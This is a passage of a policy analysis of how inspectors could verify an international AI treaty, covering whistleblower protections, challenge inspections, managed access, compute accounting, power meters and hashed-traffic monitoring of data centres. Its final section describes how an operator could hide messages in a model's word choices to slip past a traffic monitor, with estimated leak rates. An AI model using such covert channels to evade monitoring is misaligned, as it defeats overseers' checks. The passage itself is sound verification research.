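In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. He was right about the secrecy, but fission was a small field in which a few missing names stood out.

AI is a much larger field, and companies already keep a lot of their research secret. Suppose an inspectorate follows 10,000 researchers and a tenth of them stop publishing each year for ordinary reasons. It would have 1,000 cases to explain each year, so a covert project that recruited 100 researchers would be hard to notice. A better lead would be several former colleagues who stopped publishing at the same time and moved to the same town.

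Job postings could reveal that a project is hiring support staff. An advertisement for dozens of technicians with experience of cooling AI chips would be odd in a town with no declared data centre. A government could recruit privately or through a front company, but it would find staff more slowly. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for an illegal project or as customers who want to rent chips for one.

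Insider reports, intelligence and financial records matter most for enforcing a ban on research, because satellite images would not reveal a group that needs only a few chips. Scher cites a study of the methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations.

### Whistleblower law in 2025 and 2026

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, lets any employee of a large AI developer report violations of the act. Only staff responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, but the employee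 can also sue. Legislators removed contractors from the protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Under the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, staff may report a catastrophic risk to California's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the text does not list an international inspectorate. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, which would probably include a secret American project.

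Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed similar protections, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). The Senate then failed, by 50 votes to 46, to bring its version of the bill to the floor, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026), so it was unclear whether the amendment would get a vote.

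In the European Union, people with a professional link to a developer can report violations of the AI Act anonymously, in any EU language, through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. EU law has protected them against retaliation since 2 August 2026. Officials aim to tell informants within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what action they have taken, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A large training run could be over by then. The Act also exempts AI systems used only for military or national security purposes.

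These laws would do little to protect someone whose own government was running the covert project. The work might be legal there and its details classified, so prosecutors could treat a report to foreign inspectors as espionage. Foreign authorities may not be able to help either. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that American regulators already take tips from overseas but have limited powers to protect the people who send them.

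### The protections in MIRI's Article X

Article X of MIRI's draft agreement would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who give credible information in good faith, along with their families and close associates. Parties would have to forbid retaliation, including criminal charges. Non-disclosure terms would be void if they prevented a protected report. The international body would run confidential channels that let people report anonymously. Parties would also offer asylum, supply travel documents and arrange safe transit. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement.

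The main weakness is that informants would depend for protection on the government whose covert project they exposed. It could arrest an informant for tax fraud, and the other parties might never learn the real reason. Asylum helps only those who can leave, and Vanunu's abduction shows that going abroad may not be enough. Anonymity is also hard to preserve in a small project, because a request to inspect a room that only six people have seen would limit the suspects to those six.

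Article X provides for incentives but does not set a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A state that broke an AI agreement might never pay a fine, so an inspectorate would need its own fund for rewards. Scher and Thiergart think a whistleblower programme could be ready in under a year. That seems reasonable for the channels and the asylum rules, but persuading people in a police state to trust them would probably take longer.

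### Screening false tips

Rewards and asylum also attract people with nothing true to report. A rival government might invent a tip to embarrass a competitor and get inspectors into its laboratory. A violator could send dozens of false reports to keep the staff busy, or one about an empty warehouse to make the next report less believable. The false claims about Iraq show how much harm bad intelligence can do when governments want to believe it.

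AI makes forgery easier. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will fill the information environment with disinformation and noise, which would make human sources more important. An invoice or photograph sent by email would be weak evidence on its own. Inspectors could ask an informant for details that a forger would struggle to guess, such as the serial numbers of chips missing from the register or the layout of a cooling system that a satellite could photograph. They should also check whether two tips come from the same person, since intelligence services often share sources. Baker and colleagues propose paying rewards only for allegations that inspectors could confirm independently.

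They also suggest asking the accused party for clarification when evidence is ambiguous. This is sensible when an entry in a declaration is puzzling, but it could warn the operator of a hidden site, so inspectors would do better to check pictures and chip records quietly first.

The time it takes to check an informant's story can put the informant in danger, as happened to Vanunu. *The Sunday Times* had been fooled by forged Hitler diaries three years earlier, so it had a nuclear physicist question Vanunu at length and showed his evidence to a former American bomb designer. The checks supported his story, but they took weeks, and Israeli agents reached him before the newspaper published it.

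## Demanding entry to a suspected site

An inspectorate can use satellite pictures and informants to decide which building to inspect, but it still has to gain entry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, has the most detailed rules for demanding entry. It allows a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site that the accused state has no right to refuse. The IAEA's special inspections, by contrast, begin with a consultation that the state can prolong.

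### From the request to the door

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party may demand an inspection anywhere on another party's territory, whether or not the site has been declared. The request must set out the suspicion and the information behind it. The inspection goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The Council may stop it only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This takes three-quarters of all the members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

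Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex sets the timetable. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It then has 24 hours to accept the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site, or to propose a wider one. It must bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours of their landing. If the two sides still disagree about the boundary, they can negotiate there for another 72 hours, after which the host's version stands. The host must let the inspectors into the area originally requested within 108 hours of their landing. Including the 12 hours' warning, a host that uses every permitted delay has five days to prepare. Most declared sites must open within only about 39 hours of the warning.

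Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. The inspectors take over the recording when they reach the boundary. They may photograph traffic, take air and soil samples just outside the fence, and search departing vehicles within limits. They may not search people leaving the site or their private cars. The inspection can last 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

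These rules suit a chemical plant better than a data centre. Drums of nerve agent have to leave by lorry, and the agent leaves traces in walls and soil. An engineer could carry a trained model out on a drive in a pocket, which the inspectors could not search, or send it over the internet in minutes. An AI inspectorate would need to monitor the site's network connections as well as its exits. It would also need a rule requiring the host to stop deleting records as soon as it hears of the inspection. If the host broke that rule, inspectors could report the gap in the records as a violation even if they never found the model.

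### Who can start an inspection and who can stop it

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty reverses the voting rule by requiring at least 30 of the council's 51 members to approve an on-site inspection within 96 hours of the request (CTBTO, 2023). Twenty-two members can therefore block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. The accused state has up to 72 of the 96 hours to explain itself. No state has used this procedure in a real dispute because the treaty is not in force. The United States and China have signed it but not ratified it.

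The two versions of MIRI's draft AI agreement have different rules for approving a challenge inspection. In the paper by Scher and colleagues, an inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The other version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. Its Council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and could approve an inspection by simple majority.

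| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Any party | Any party | Any party, or the Council can act on its staff's analysis |
| Vote | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council stop it within 12 hours | At least 30 votes in favour within 96 hours | Consensus in the paper, a majority in the web version |
| Notice | At least 12 hours before the team lands, then up to 108 hours until entry | At least 24 hours before the team lands, which must be within 6 days of the request | Access within 24 hours of the Council's call |
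| Perimeter control | Inspectors watch the exits and can search vehicles, but not people leaving | No exit checks in the treaty's main article on verification | Officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving |
| Area | The site, with a boundary at least 10 metres outside its buildings | An inspection area, under rules in the treaty's Protocol | The suspected site |
| Yearly limit | None | None, but a state need not accept two at once | 20 in each party's territory |

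The paper's consensus rule is a serious weakness because it would let the United States or China block an inspection of itself with a single vote. Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the chemical weapons one, in which it is very hard to stop an inspection. Under the draft, each country could still use its own intelligence services and would be entitled to everything the international body collects. A veto would look suspicious, but it would leave the other side without evidence, much as North Korea's refusal did in 1993. The majority rule is better for inspectors because neither country could block an inspection alone, but that would also make Washington and Beijing less likely to agree to it.

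Both versions also require the inspected state to approve the inspectors. Article X in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires the international agency to keep lists of people the parties have approved. This should prevent disputes over inspectors at the time of an inspection, provided states approve enough people in advance. But neither version gives the Council a deadline for its decision, so the 24 hours might not start until weeks after the request. If the accuser asks for an explanation first, the accused state has five days to give one.

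The limit of 20 visits a year is high by the standards of earlier arms control, but too low for inspectors to search by trial and error. If they picked 20 buildings at random from the 500 or so suspects in the earlier satellite example, they would have about a 4 per cent chance of visiting the hidden data centre. They would first have to narrow the list a great deal, using chip records, pictures or informants.

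### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the chemical weapons treaty took effect in 1997, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. States have had many occasions to request one. In April 2018, for example, a Syrian government helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma and killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons.

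If these governments knew enough to choose targets, they probably knew enough to request an inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that they should have requested one. One target was the Barzah research centre near Damascus, which OPCW inspectors had visited twice in 2017 under a separate arrangement without finding a violation. Those results were not very reassuring, because Syria had postponed the first visit for security reasons, giving it 38 days' warning in all, and the inspectors did not see every area.

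A government has several reasons not to request an inspection. It may have to reveal a secret source to support its request, and the accused state can retaliate by demanding to see one of the accuser's own military sites. An inspection that finds nothing also helps the accused. Suppose other governments think there is a 50 per cent chance of a violation, and inspectors would detect a real violation half the time. By the formula given earlier, finding nothing would lower those governments' estimate to one in three, even if the accuser's own source were excellent. After five days' delay, inspectors are unlikely to find anything as obvious as a filled shell.

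States have usually preferred milder methods than demanding entry. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain, and its members worked out the mandates case by case. The IAEA likewise relies on complementary access. An AI agreement would probably need a similar way to visit a site without accusing anyone, because governments might not request an inspection if doing so would start a diplomatic crisis.

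The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations that nobody knows about, but it did not deter Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a decade of failed efforts by OPCW members to bring Syria into compliance, until the government fell and its successor promised full cooperation in 2025. The OPCW (2026) has since visited 20 locations there and received 34 boxes of documents, access that the right to demand entry had never secured. It thinks Syria should perhaps have declared at least two of the locations.

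The OPCW would also face practical problems if someone did ask for an inspection. In May 2025 a quarter of the member states had not arranged the two-year visas that inspectors are supposed to have. Fifty-one had not named an airport or other point of entry, and 107 had given no information about which radio frequencies a team could use. These details would be urgent for an AI inspectorate with only 24 hours to reach a site. States would have to settle them when they joined, because a state about to be inspected has an incentive to delay visas.

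### Who inspects, and what sets an inspection off

Most arms control inspectors have worked for one of the governments concerned. For 13 years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every lorry that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) compares such arrangements using a database at Uppsala University of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. The analysis grew out of a two-day research event.

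In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47 per cent of the time, against about 5 per cent for two-party treaties. The proposed explanation is that two governments can organise visits to each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections would be very hard to coordinate, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politics. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

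These are correlations in a small sample, and many of the two-party treaties were between Washington and Moscow, so the figures partly reflect the habits of two governments. At least one finding does not hold outside the database. All ten of the database's clauses against interfering with other states' satellites and other national technical means came from two-party treaties, but the test ban treaty, which is open to every state, also has such a clause.

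The figures still raise a question about the plan in MIRI's paper to start with two states and try to add the rest. If a treaty between only the United States and China followed past practice, the two countries would send their own inspectors to each other's sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI treaty with many members would need a new organisation that relied mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and used inspections to follow up anomalies.

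They also propose automatic triggers, so that an unexplained jump in a site's computing, for example, would lead to an inspection without any government having to accuse another. They argue that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful patron, and Syria, which had Russia's support, fits that pattern.

This would remove the biggest obstacle to using the procedure, but it would also remove a filter against mistakes. If software checked a country's 200 declared data centres every month and 1 per cent of the checks raised a false alarm, there would be 24 false alarms a year, more than the 20 inspections that MIRI's draft allows. A violator might also set off alarms at innocent sites to use up the quota. Analysts could rule out most false alarms by first asking the operator for an explanation, and routine visits might not need to count towards the limit. Triggers would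 work best at sites that someone is already monitoring.

Staffing may be a more immediate problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits most inspectors to seven years' service, though in 2024 its members let it start rehiring former inspectors. An AI inspectorate could hire ordinary technicians to count chips and check power meters, but it would still need some people who could recognise a disguised training run, and AI companies would be competing to hire them.

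The rules could also go out of date. The chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change substantially every six to 24 months. If every revision needed the consent of all the parties, inspectors might still be looking for training methods that nobody used any more. The parties could let technical staff update the procedures, but governments would then be agreeing to inspections without knowing in advance what they would involve.

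### What a government fears from inspectors

In the test ban talks of 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The talks show that a dispute over numbers can end up having little to do with the evidence. In December 1962, Khrushchev had written to President Kennedy that an American negotiator had said two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had mentioned eight to ten.

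Neither side's proposed number of inspections would have guaranteed catching a secret test. If ten of 100 unexplained tremors in a year were secret tests, three inspections at random would have a 27 per cent chance of catching at least one, and seven would have a 53 per cent chance. Good seismic evidence about which tremors to inspect would have improved the odds more than four extra visits. But the Soviet leadership saw each visit as an opportunity for Western spying, and American opponents of a ban could always describe a test that inspectors might miss.

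One possible way to hide a nuclear test was to explode the bomb in a huge underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, notes that the method was real but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and what other signs the test would leave. Critics of the treaty chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. Critics of an AI agreement could make similar assumptions about distributed training or secret improvements in algorithms. Some of their objections would be sound, so negotiators could not dismiss them all as sabotage.

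The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give a more general reason why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival to know that the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. Agreement is possible only if the access one side needs is no more than the other can safely give, so two states may fail to agree even when both would prefer fewer weapons.

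Governments have good grounds for this fear. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq the month before. Iraq hid weapons work during much of the inspection period and had its own reasons to complain, but the reports made it harder for later inspectors in any country to maintain that they were only there to inspect.

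The problem is worst where forbidden and permitted work happen in the same place. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biological weapons. A silo is easy to recognise from outside and has little to do with civilian life, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets. Daley places AI between the two. A large cluster of chips is a conspicuous industrial site, but the same chips may serve customers, company researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

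An inspector at such a site might come across several kinds of secret. The model's weights, or parameters, may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, but they take up hundreds of gigabytes, so nobody could memorise them. Stealing them would require attaching a device or copying a drive, which guards can watch for. Algorithms are harder to protect, because a valuable training method may fit on a whiteboard, and a skilled inspector who saw it for a minute could understand and remember it.

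Cloud companies hold their customers' data, and even a list of customers could be useful to a competitor or a spy. Military work may be the most sensitive, since an inspector could learn which sites support it and how quickly the state could shift more chips to it in a crisis. Scher and colleagues accept that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. They would let the international body use more automated checks and fewer foreign visits at such sites, while acknowledging that some parties might think this unfair. Having fewer visits would also give a violator a reason to put a secret project at one of these sites.

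Daley thinks AI makes the old problem self-reinforcing. Even a harmless-looking series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines it with satellite pictures and job advertisements. The rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. A government that fears this will release less information. Opponents of the agreement then use the added doubt about its compliance to demand more intrusive checks, which makes the government more afraid of spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

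This argument rests on history and logic, and has not yet been tested in an AI negotiation. The Votkinsk inspections show that bitter rivals can accept very intrusive inspection when they want an agreement enough. Daley's example assumes that both countries would value early warning of each other's progress, but a government hoping for a permanent lead would not.

### Managed access

The usual response to fears of spying is managed access, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. In a chemical weapons inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. It may limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals, so that the inspectors do not learn the recipe of a legal product. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to a room.

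The host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is innocent, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. It may not restrict access to conceal a violation, though it may take account of constitutional limits on searches. The inspectors' report must describe how much access and cooperation they received. Before the convention existed, Britain tested such inspections at its own military sites and presented the results to the other negotiators. A government worried about AI inspections could do the same at one of its own data centres without needing anyone's permission.

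Some of these techniques would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection. The chemical weapons rules let a host cover computers or log them off, which is sensible when inspectors are looking for nerve agent. But in a data centre, inspectors need to examine the computers themselves. If the host covered the racks and logged off the servers, they could do little more than count the equipment.

Random selection would transfer better. The host lets inspectors choose a limited number of buildings, rooms or machines, and keeps the rest closed. In the earlier example, 20,000 of the 50,000 chips at a declared site are secretly training a model. With eight chips to a server, the site has 6,250 servers, and inspectors who picked ten at random would have a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one used in the training. That assumes the operator has not stopped the run before the inspectors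 choose, and that the inspectors can tell what a server has been doing.

The limit on chemical analysis also suggests that AI inspectors could use a test that reveals only whether a site complies with the treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which data centres install hardware built only for verification, and both sides also check a separate data centre that can run computations without exposing private data. Inspectors might then learn that a run stayed below the compute threshold without seeing the code or the model, but both sides would have to trust the checking equipment.

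Daley says such systems need "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than relying on their promise to ignore everything else. He cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it a conjecture that the approach would hold up against a hostile state. Some leaks are unavoidable, because a team that walks through a building learns roughly how large it is, what cooling it has and how many people work there, whatever the inspectors' equipment records.

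### Rehearsing with a rival

In August 1988 a Soviet team measured a nuclear explosion at the American test site in Nevada, and in September an American team did the same at the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. A 1974 treaty had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and doubted that seismic readings from abroad could show whether Soviet tests stayed below the limit. The Americans preferred to use a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. Both countries also recorded the shocks with seismometers, so they could compare the two methods.

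This was the Joint Verification Experiment, which gave each side practical experience of the other's equipment and of hosting foreigners at one of its most secret sites. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that year.

Several proposals would apply the idea to AI. Amodo names the experiment as an inspiration for AI verification research, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites it as an example of rivals working together on verification. MIRI lists joint tests of verification methods among the steps the United States and China could take toward a full agreement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western authors, discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust.

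In a small first experiment, the host might train a model of no commercial value on 200 H100s for about 35 hours (10^22 FLOP) while the visitors tried to estimate the size of the run from their own instruments. The two sides could then compare the estimate with the true figure. Next, the host could disguise a training run as ordinary customer traffic to see whether the visitors noticed. A third team could also examine the visitors' data for anything it revealed about the host beyond the size of the run. Negotiators could use the measured error rates and leaks when they argued about how many inspections were enough.

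The comparison with 1988 is imperfect. A host can muffle an explosion's shock wave only with great effort, whereas an AI operator can disguise a training run by changing software. Instruments tested with a cooperative host could look more effective than they would be against one determined to cheat, and each side would probably keep secret its best methods for hiding a run. AI methods also change quickly. Daley points to an expert group that spent two decades testing ideas for the test ban treaty's monitoring system, and thinks AI would need short test cycles that scientists could revise as they went.

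Political will also came first in 1988, when Reagan and Gorbachev had already signed one major arms treaty and wanted progress on another. Signs of it were mixed in 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May to start government talks on AI, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, but Trump has since rejected cooperation on AI safety.

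Scientists may be able to act before their governments settle this. In 1986, two years before the official experiment, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismometers near Soviet and American nuclear test sites, and American scientists took readings near Semipalatinsk that summer. Universities in the United States and China could run a similar trial on a few rented servers that held no secrets, although American export controls and Chinese data laws might restrict what equipment and results they could share.

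## What inspectors could establish inside a data centre

What inspectors can prove inside a data centre depends largely on whether the state had declared it. If it had not, they have only what they find there. Declared sites may already have meters and recorders installed under the agreement, but finding AI chips at one proves nothing by itself.

### An undeclared site

In the imagined case at the start, 20,000 missing H100s may have been training a model in an old aluminium works. If the agreement requires owners to register their chips, inspectors could show a breach just by finding them there, and could match the serial numbers with the makers' records. Showing that the chips had trained a forbidden model would be much harder.

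Inspectors could find some evidence of a data centre's purpose in its hardware. Nvidia's H20 has more memory than an H100 but only about 15 per cent of its speed at 16-bit precision, so a hall full of H20s is better suited to inference (running finished models) than to training. A fast network joining thousands of chips suggests training, because the chips must all exchange corrections to the model. Fast links inside a single server are weak evidence either way, since Scher and Thiergart note that both training and inference benefit from them.

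Electricity records can rule out a training run. At 1,400 watts per H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, one kilowatt-hour is enough for about 10^18 FLOP, so the example run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would need about 35 million kilowatt-hours. If the data centre drew only 5 million and had no generators of its own, nobody trained that model there on H100s. If it drew 35 million, the operator might have used the chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

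The best evidence would be on the storage drives, which might hold the training data, logs of the run or the model itself. A model file alone would show how many parameters the model has, but not how many tokens it was trained on, which also affects the size of the run. Nor would it show whether the operator trained the model at that site, trained it elsewhere or stole it.

| What inspectors could examine | What it would show | How long it might survive clearing |
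|---|---|---|
| Files on storage drives | The model, its training data or its logs | Seconds, if the drives are encrypted and the operator deletes the key |
| Logs in servers and switches | Which jobs ran and which machines exchanged data | Minutes |
| Chips and their memory | How much the site could compute, and who bought the chips | A day or two |
| Network cables and switches | Whether thousands of chips could work on one model | Days |
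| Transformers, generators and cooling | The most power the site could use | Weeks or months |
| The power company's records | When the site was running, and how hard | Years, unless the state alters them |
| Staff | What the project was for | Years, though the host can coach people or send them away |

A host might be able to remove the chips before inspectors entered. A hall of 20,000 chips, in servers of eight that weigh about 130 kilograms each, would hold 325 tonnes of servers, or some 16 lorryloads. If two technicians could remove a server in half an hour, 50 pairs would empty the hall in about 25 hours. A host that used every delay in the chemical weapons rules would have five days. These times are rough estimates, since no AI inspector has tested them.

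The files that would identify a training run disappear first. Equipment such as electrical transformers and cooling pipes lasts longest, but it shows only that the site used a lot of power. At a cleared nuclear site, by contrast, the uranium particles left behind can show what was done there.

Inspectors could also interview technicians separately about details that can be checked, such as how many servers stood in a row or when the cooling failed. Baker and colleagues note that the value of these interviews would depend on how well complicit staff can lie.

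### Compute accounting at a declared site

At a declared site, inspectors can try to account for all the computing the chips could have done. They start with the total, subtract the work they have checked and the time they know the chips were idle, and see whether the remainder is big enough for a violation:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − checked work − confirmed idle time

Take the site with 50,000 H100s that secretly uses 20,000 of them for training. In 30 days its chips have 36 million chip-hours available. The operator declares 33 million for its chatbot and 3 million for repairs and idle time. Inspectors confirm the idle time, but when they re-run a sample of the chatbot's work on the same kind of chip, they find that all the declared answers should have taken only 18.6 million chip-hours:

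36 − 18.6 − 3 = 14.4 million chip-hours

In 30 days, 20,000 chips running at 40 per cent utilisation can perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European Union's threshold. If an operator used more chip time than its declared work seems to require, the excess could be due to undeclared training or just slow software. To tell which, inspectors need to know how fast an efficient operator could have done the same work, and Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems.

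A violator who spread a training run over a year would leave a much smaller discrepancy each month. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, which is 19 per cent of this site's capacity for a month but 1.6 per cent of its capacity for a year. A run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would take 0.16 per cent of the year's capacity. Inspectors who checked the accounts month by month and ignored small discrepancies could miss either run.

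### Why a power meter is not enough

A sealed meter on the supply cable seems a natural check, because every operation uses energy and the operator cannot alter the reading. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing such a meter would fail to rule out. The difficulty is that some operations need far more energy than others. On Nvidia's A100, an older chip, the cost ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the precision of the numbers. Even at 16-bit precision it varied by a factor of two with the values that the chip was multiplying. An operator could therefore run the declared work on values that need little energy and spend the saving on hidden work. As a share of the chip's capacity, the energy would allow hidden work of up to

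*h* × (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / *r*₃ + *b*

Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that declared work uses, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, *r*₃ is the energy per hidden operation, and *b* allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The measured values are 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 trillionths of a joule for *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, and about 0.26 for *b*. With these values, the worst case is that declared work uses 42 per cent of the chip's capacity and hidden work reaches 1.16 times its normal capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes twice as fast.

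This ceiling assumes that every condition favours the cheat at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid filler work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The ceiling would fall to 0.34 if inspectors re-ran the declared work to measure its energy use, but they would also need to know the chip's clock speed, and no method for establishing that is ready. With several more assumptions in the inspectors' favour, the ceiling fell to 0.059.

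At a site with 50,000 H100s, even 0.059 would amount to about 7.6 × 10^24 operations a month, enough to pass 10^25 in under six weeks. This estimate is rough because the researchers measured A100s one at a time, but it still suggests that inspectors cannot rely on energy totals without also checking the declared work.

### Checking records without reading them

An operator will not want inspectors to read customers' messages or copy its model. It can instead give them cryptographic hashes of its records. A hash is a short string, typically 32 bytes long, calculated from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Handing over a hash therefore commits the operator to a record without revealing it.

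*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that invites criticism from specialists, describes how inspectors could use these commitments:

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of servers, and calculate hashes of it. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic.
2. Later, perhaps months later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
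3. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed computing room on its own site. If the data is missing or gives a different hash, the operator has failed the check.
4. Machines in the room repeat the computation, using the same model and the same input, and compare the result with the record. The machine that does the heavy work never receives the recorded answer, so it cannot simply copy it.
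5. Each side has its own computer in the room, and no result leaves until the two agree. Normally the inspectors learn only that the records passed.

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The operator saves copies of the model during the run, and the inspectors start from one copy and check whether training it with the declared data and code produces the next. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator may be able to forge records of training it never did, so inspectors would also need tests for forgeries.

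Random checks are effective against large-scale fabrication. At the site above, 14.4 million of the 33 million declared chip-hours of chatbot work never happened. If the operator invented records to cover them, ten random checks would have a better than 99 per cent chance of including a false one. Inspectors would need about 1,900 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator who faked only 0.16 per cent of a year's work. Inspectors would also have to search for duplicates, because an operator could compute one answer and record it a thousand times.

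A check can fail even when the operator has done nothing wrong, because AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding errors can then change a word in the answer. Engineers can now prevent this by using the same hardware and software and grouping requests in the same way. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that prevents it, reportedly with little loss of speed. A stray fault could still cause a mismatch, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate any that occur.

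Nobody has yet built the whole system. In the draft, it is meant to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. It is also meant to use parts already on sale, so that installation takes weeks or months.

### Recording traffic at the site boundary

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed design for the recording device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in April by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Their device sits where the site's internal network connects to the outside world. It hashes the traffic and blocks ways an operator could hide a message in it, such as using spare fields in the data packets or varying exactly when each packet leaves.

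Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Simple glass splitters copy the light in the fibre, so the operator can see everything that is sent to the inspectors and recalculate every hash. An inspector could try to uncover short messages by hashing likely phrases and looking for matches. The designers recommend putting at least ten tokens into each hash, which would make guessing impractical.

For a site with 100,000 chips, the inspectors would have to store up to 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes) of hashes a year, and the operator up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic. The operator's drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre, and grouping the data better could greatly reduce the storage needed. So far only a design and a slow software simulation exist, but a small team of engineers could probably build a demonstration device in a few months.

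The main way to defeat the device is to hide a message in the model's answers. A model often has several reasonable choices for the next word, and the operator can encode the message in which ones are picked. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token would get past a check that tolerates small rounding differences. At that rate, 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out the 800-gigabyte example model in under two days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

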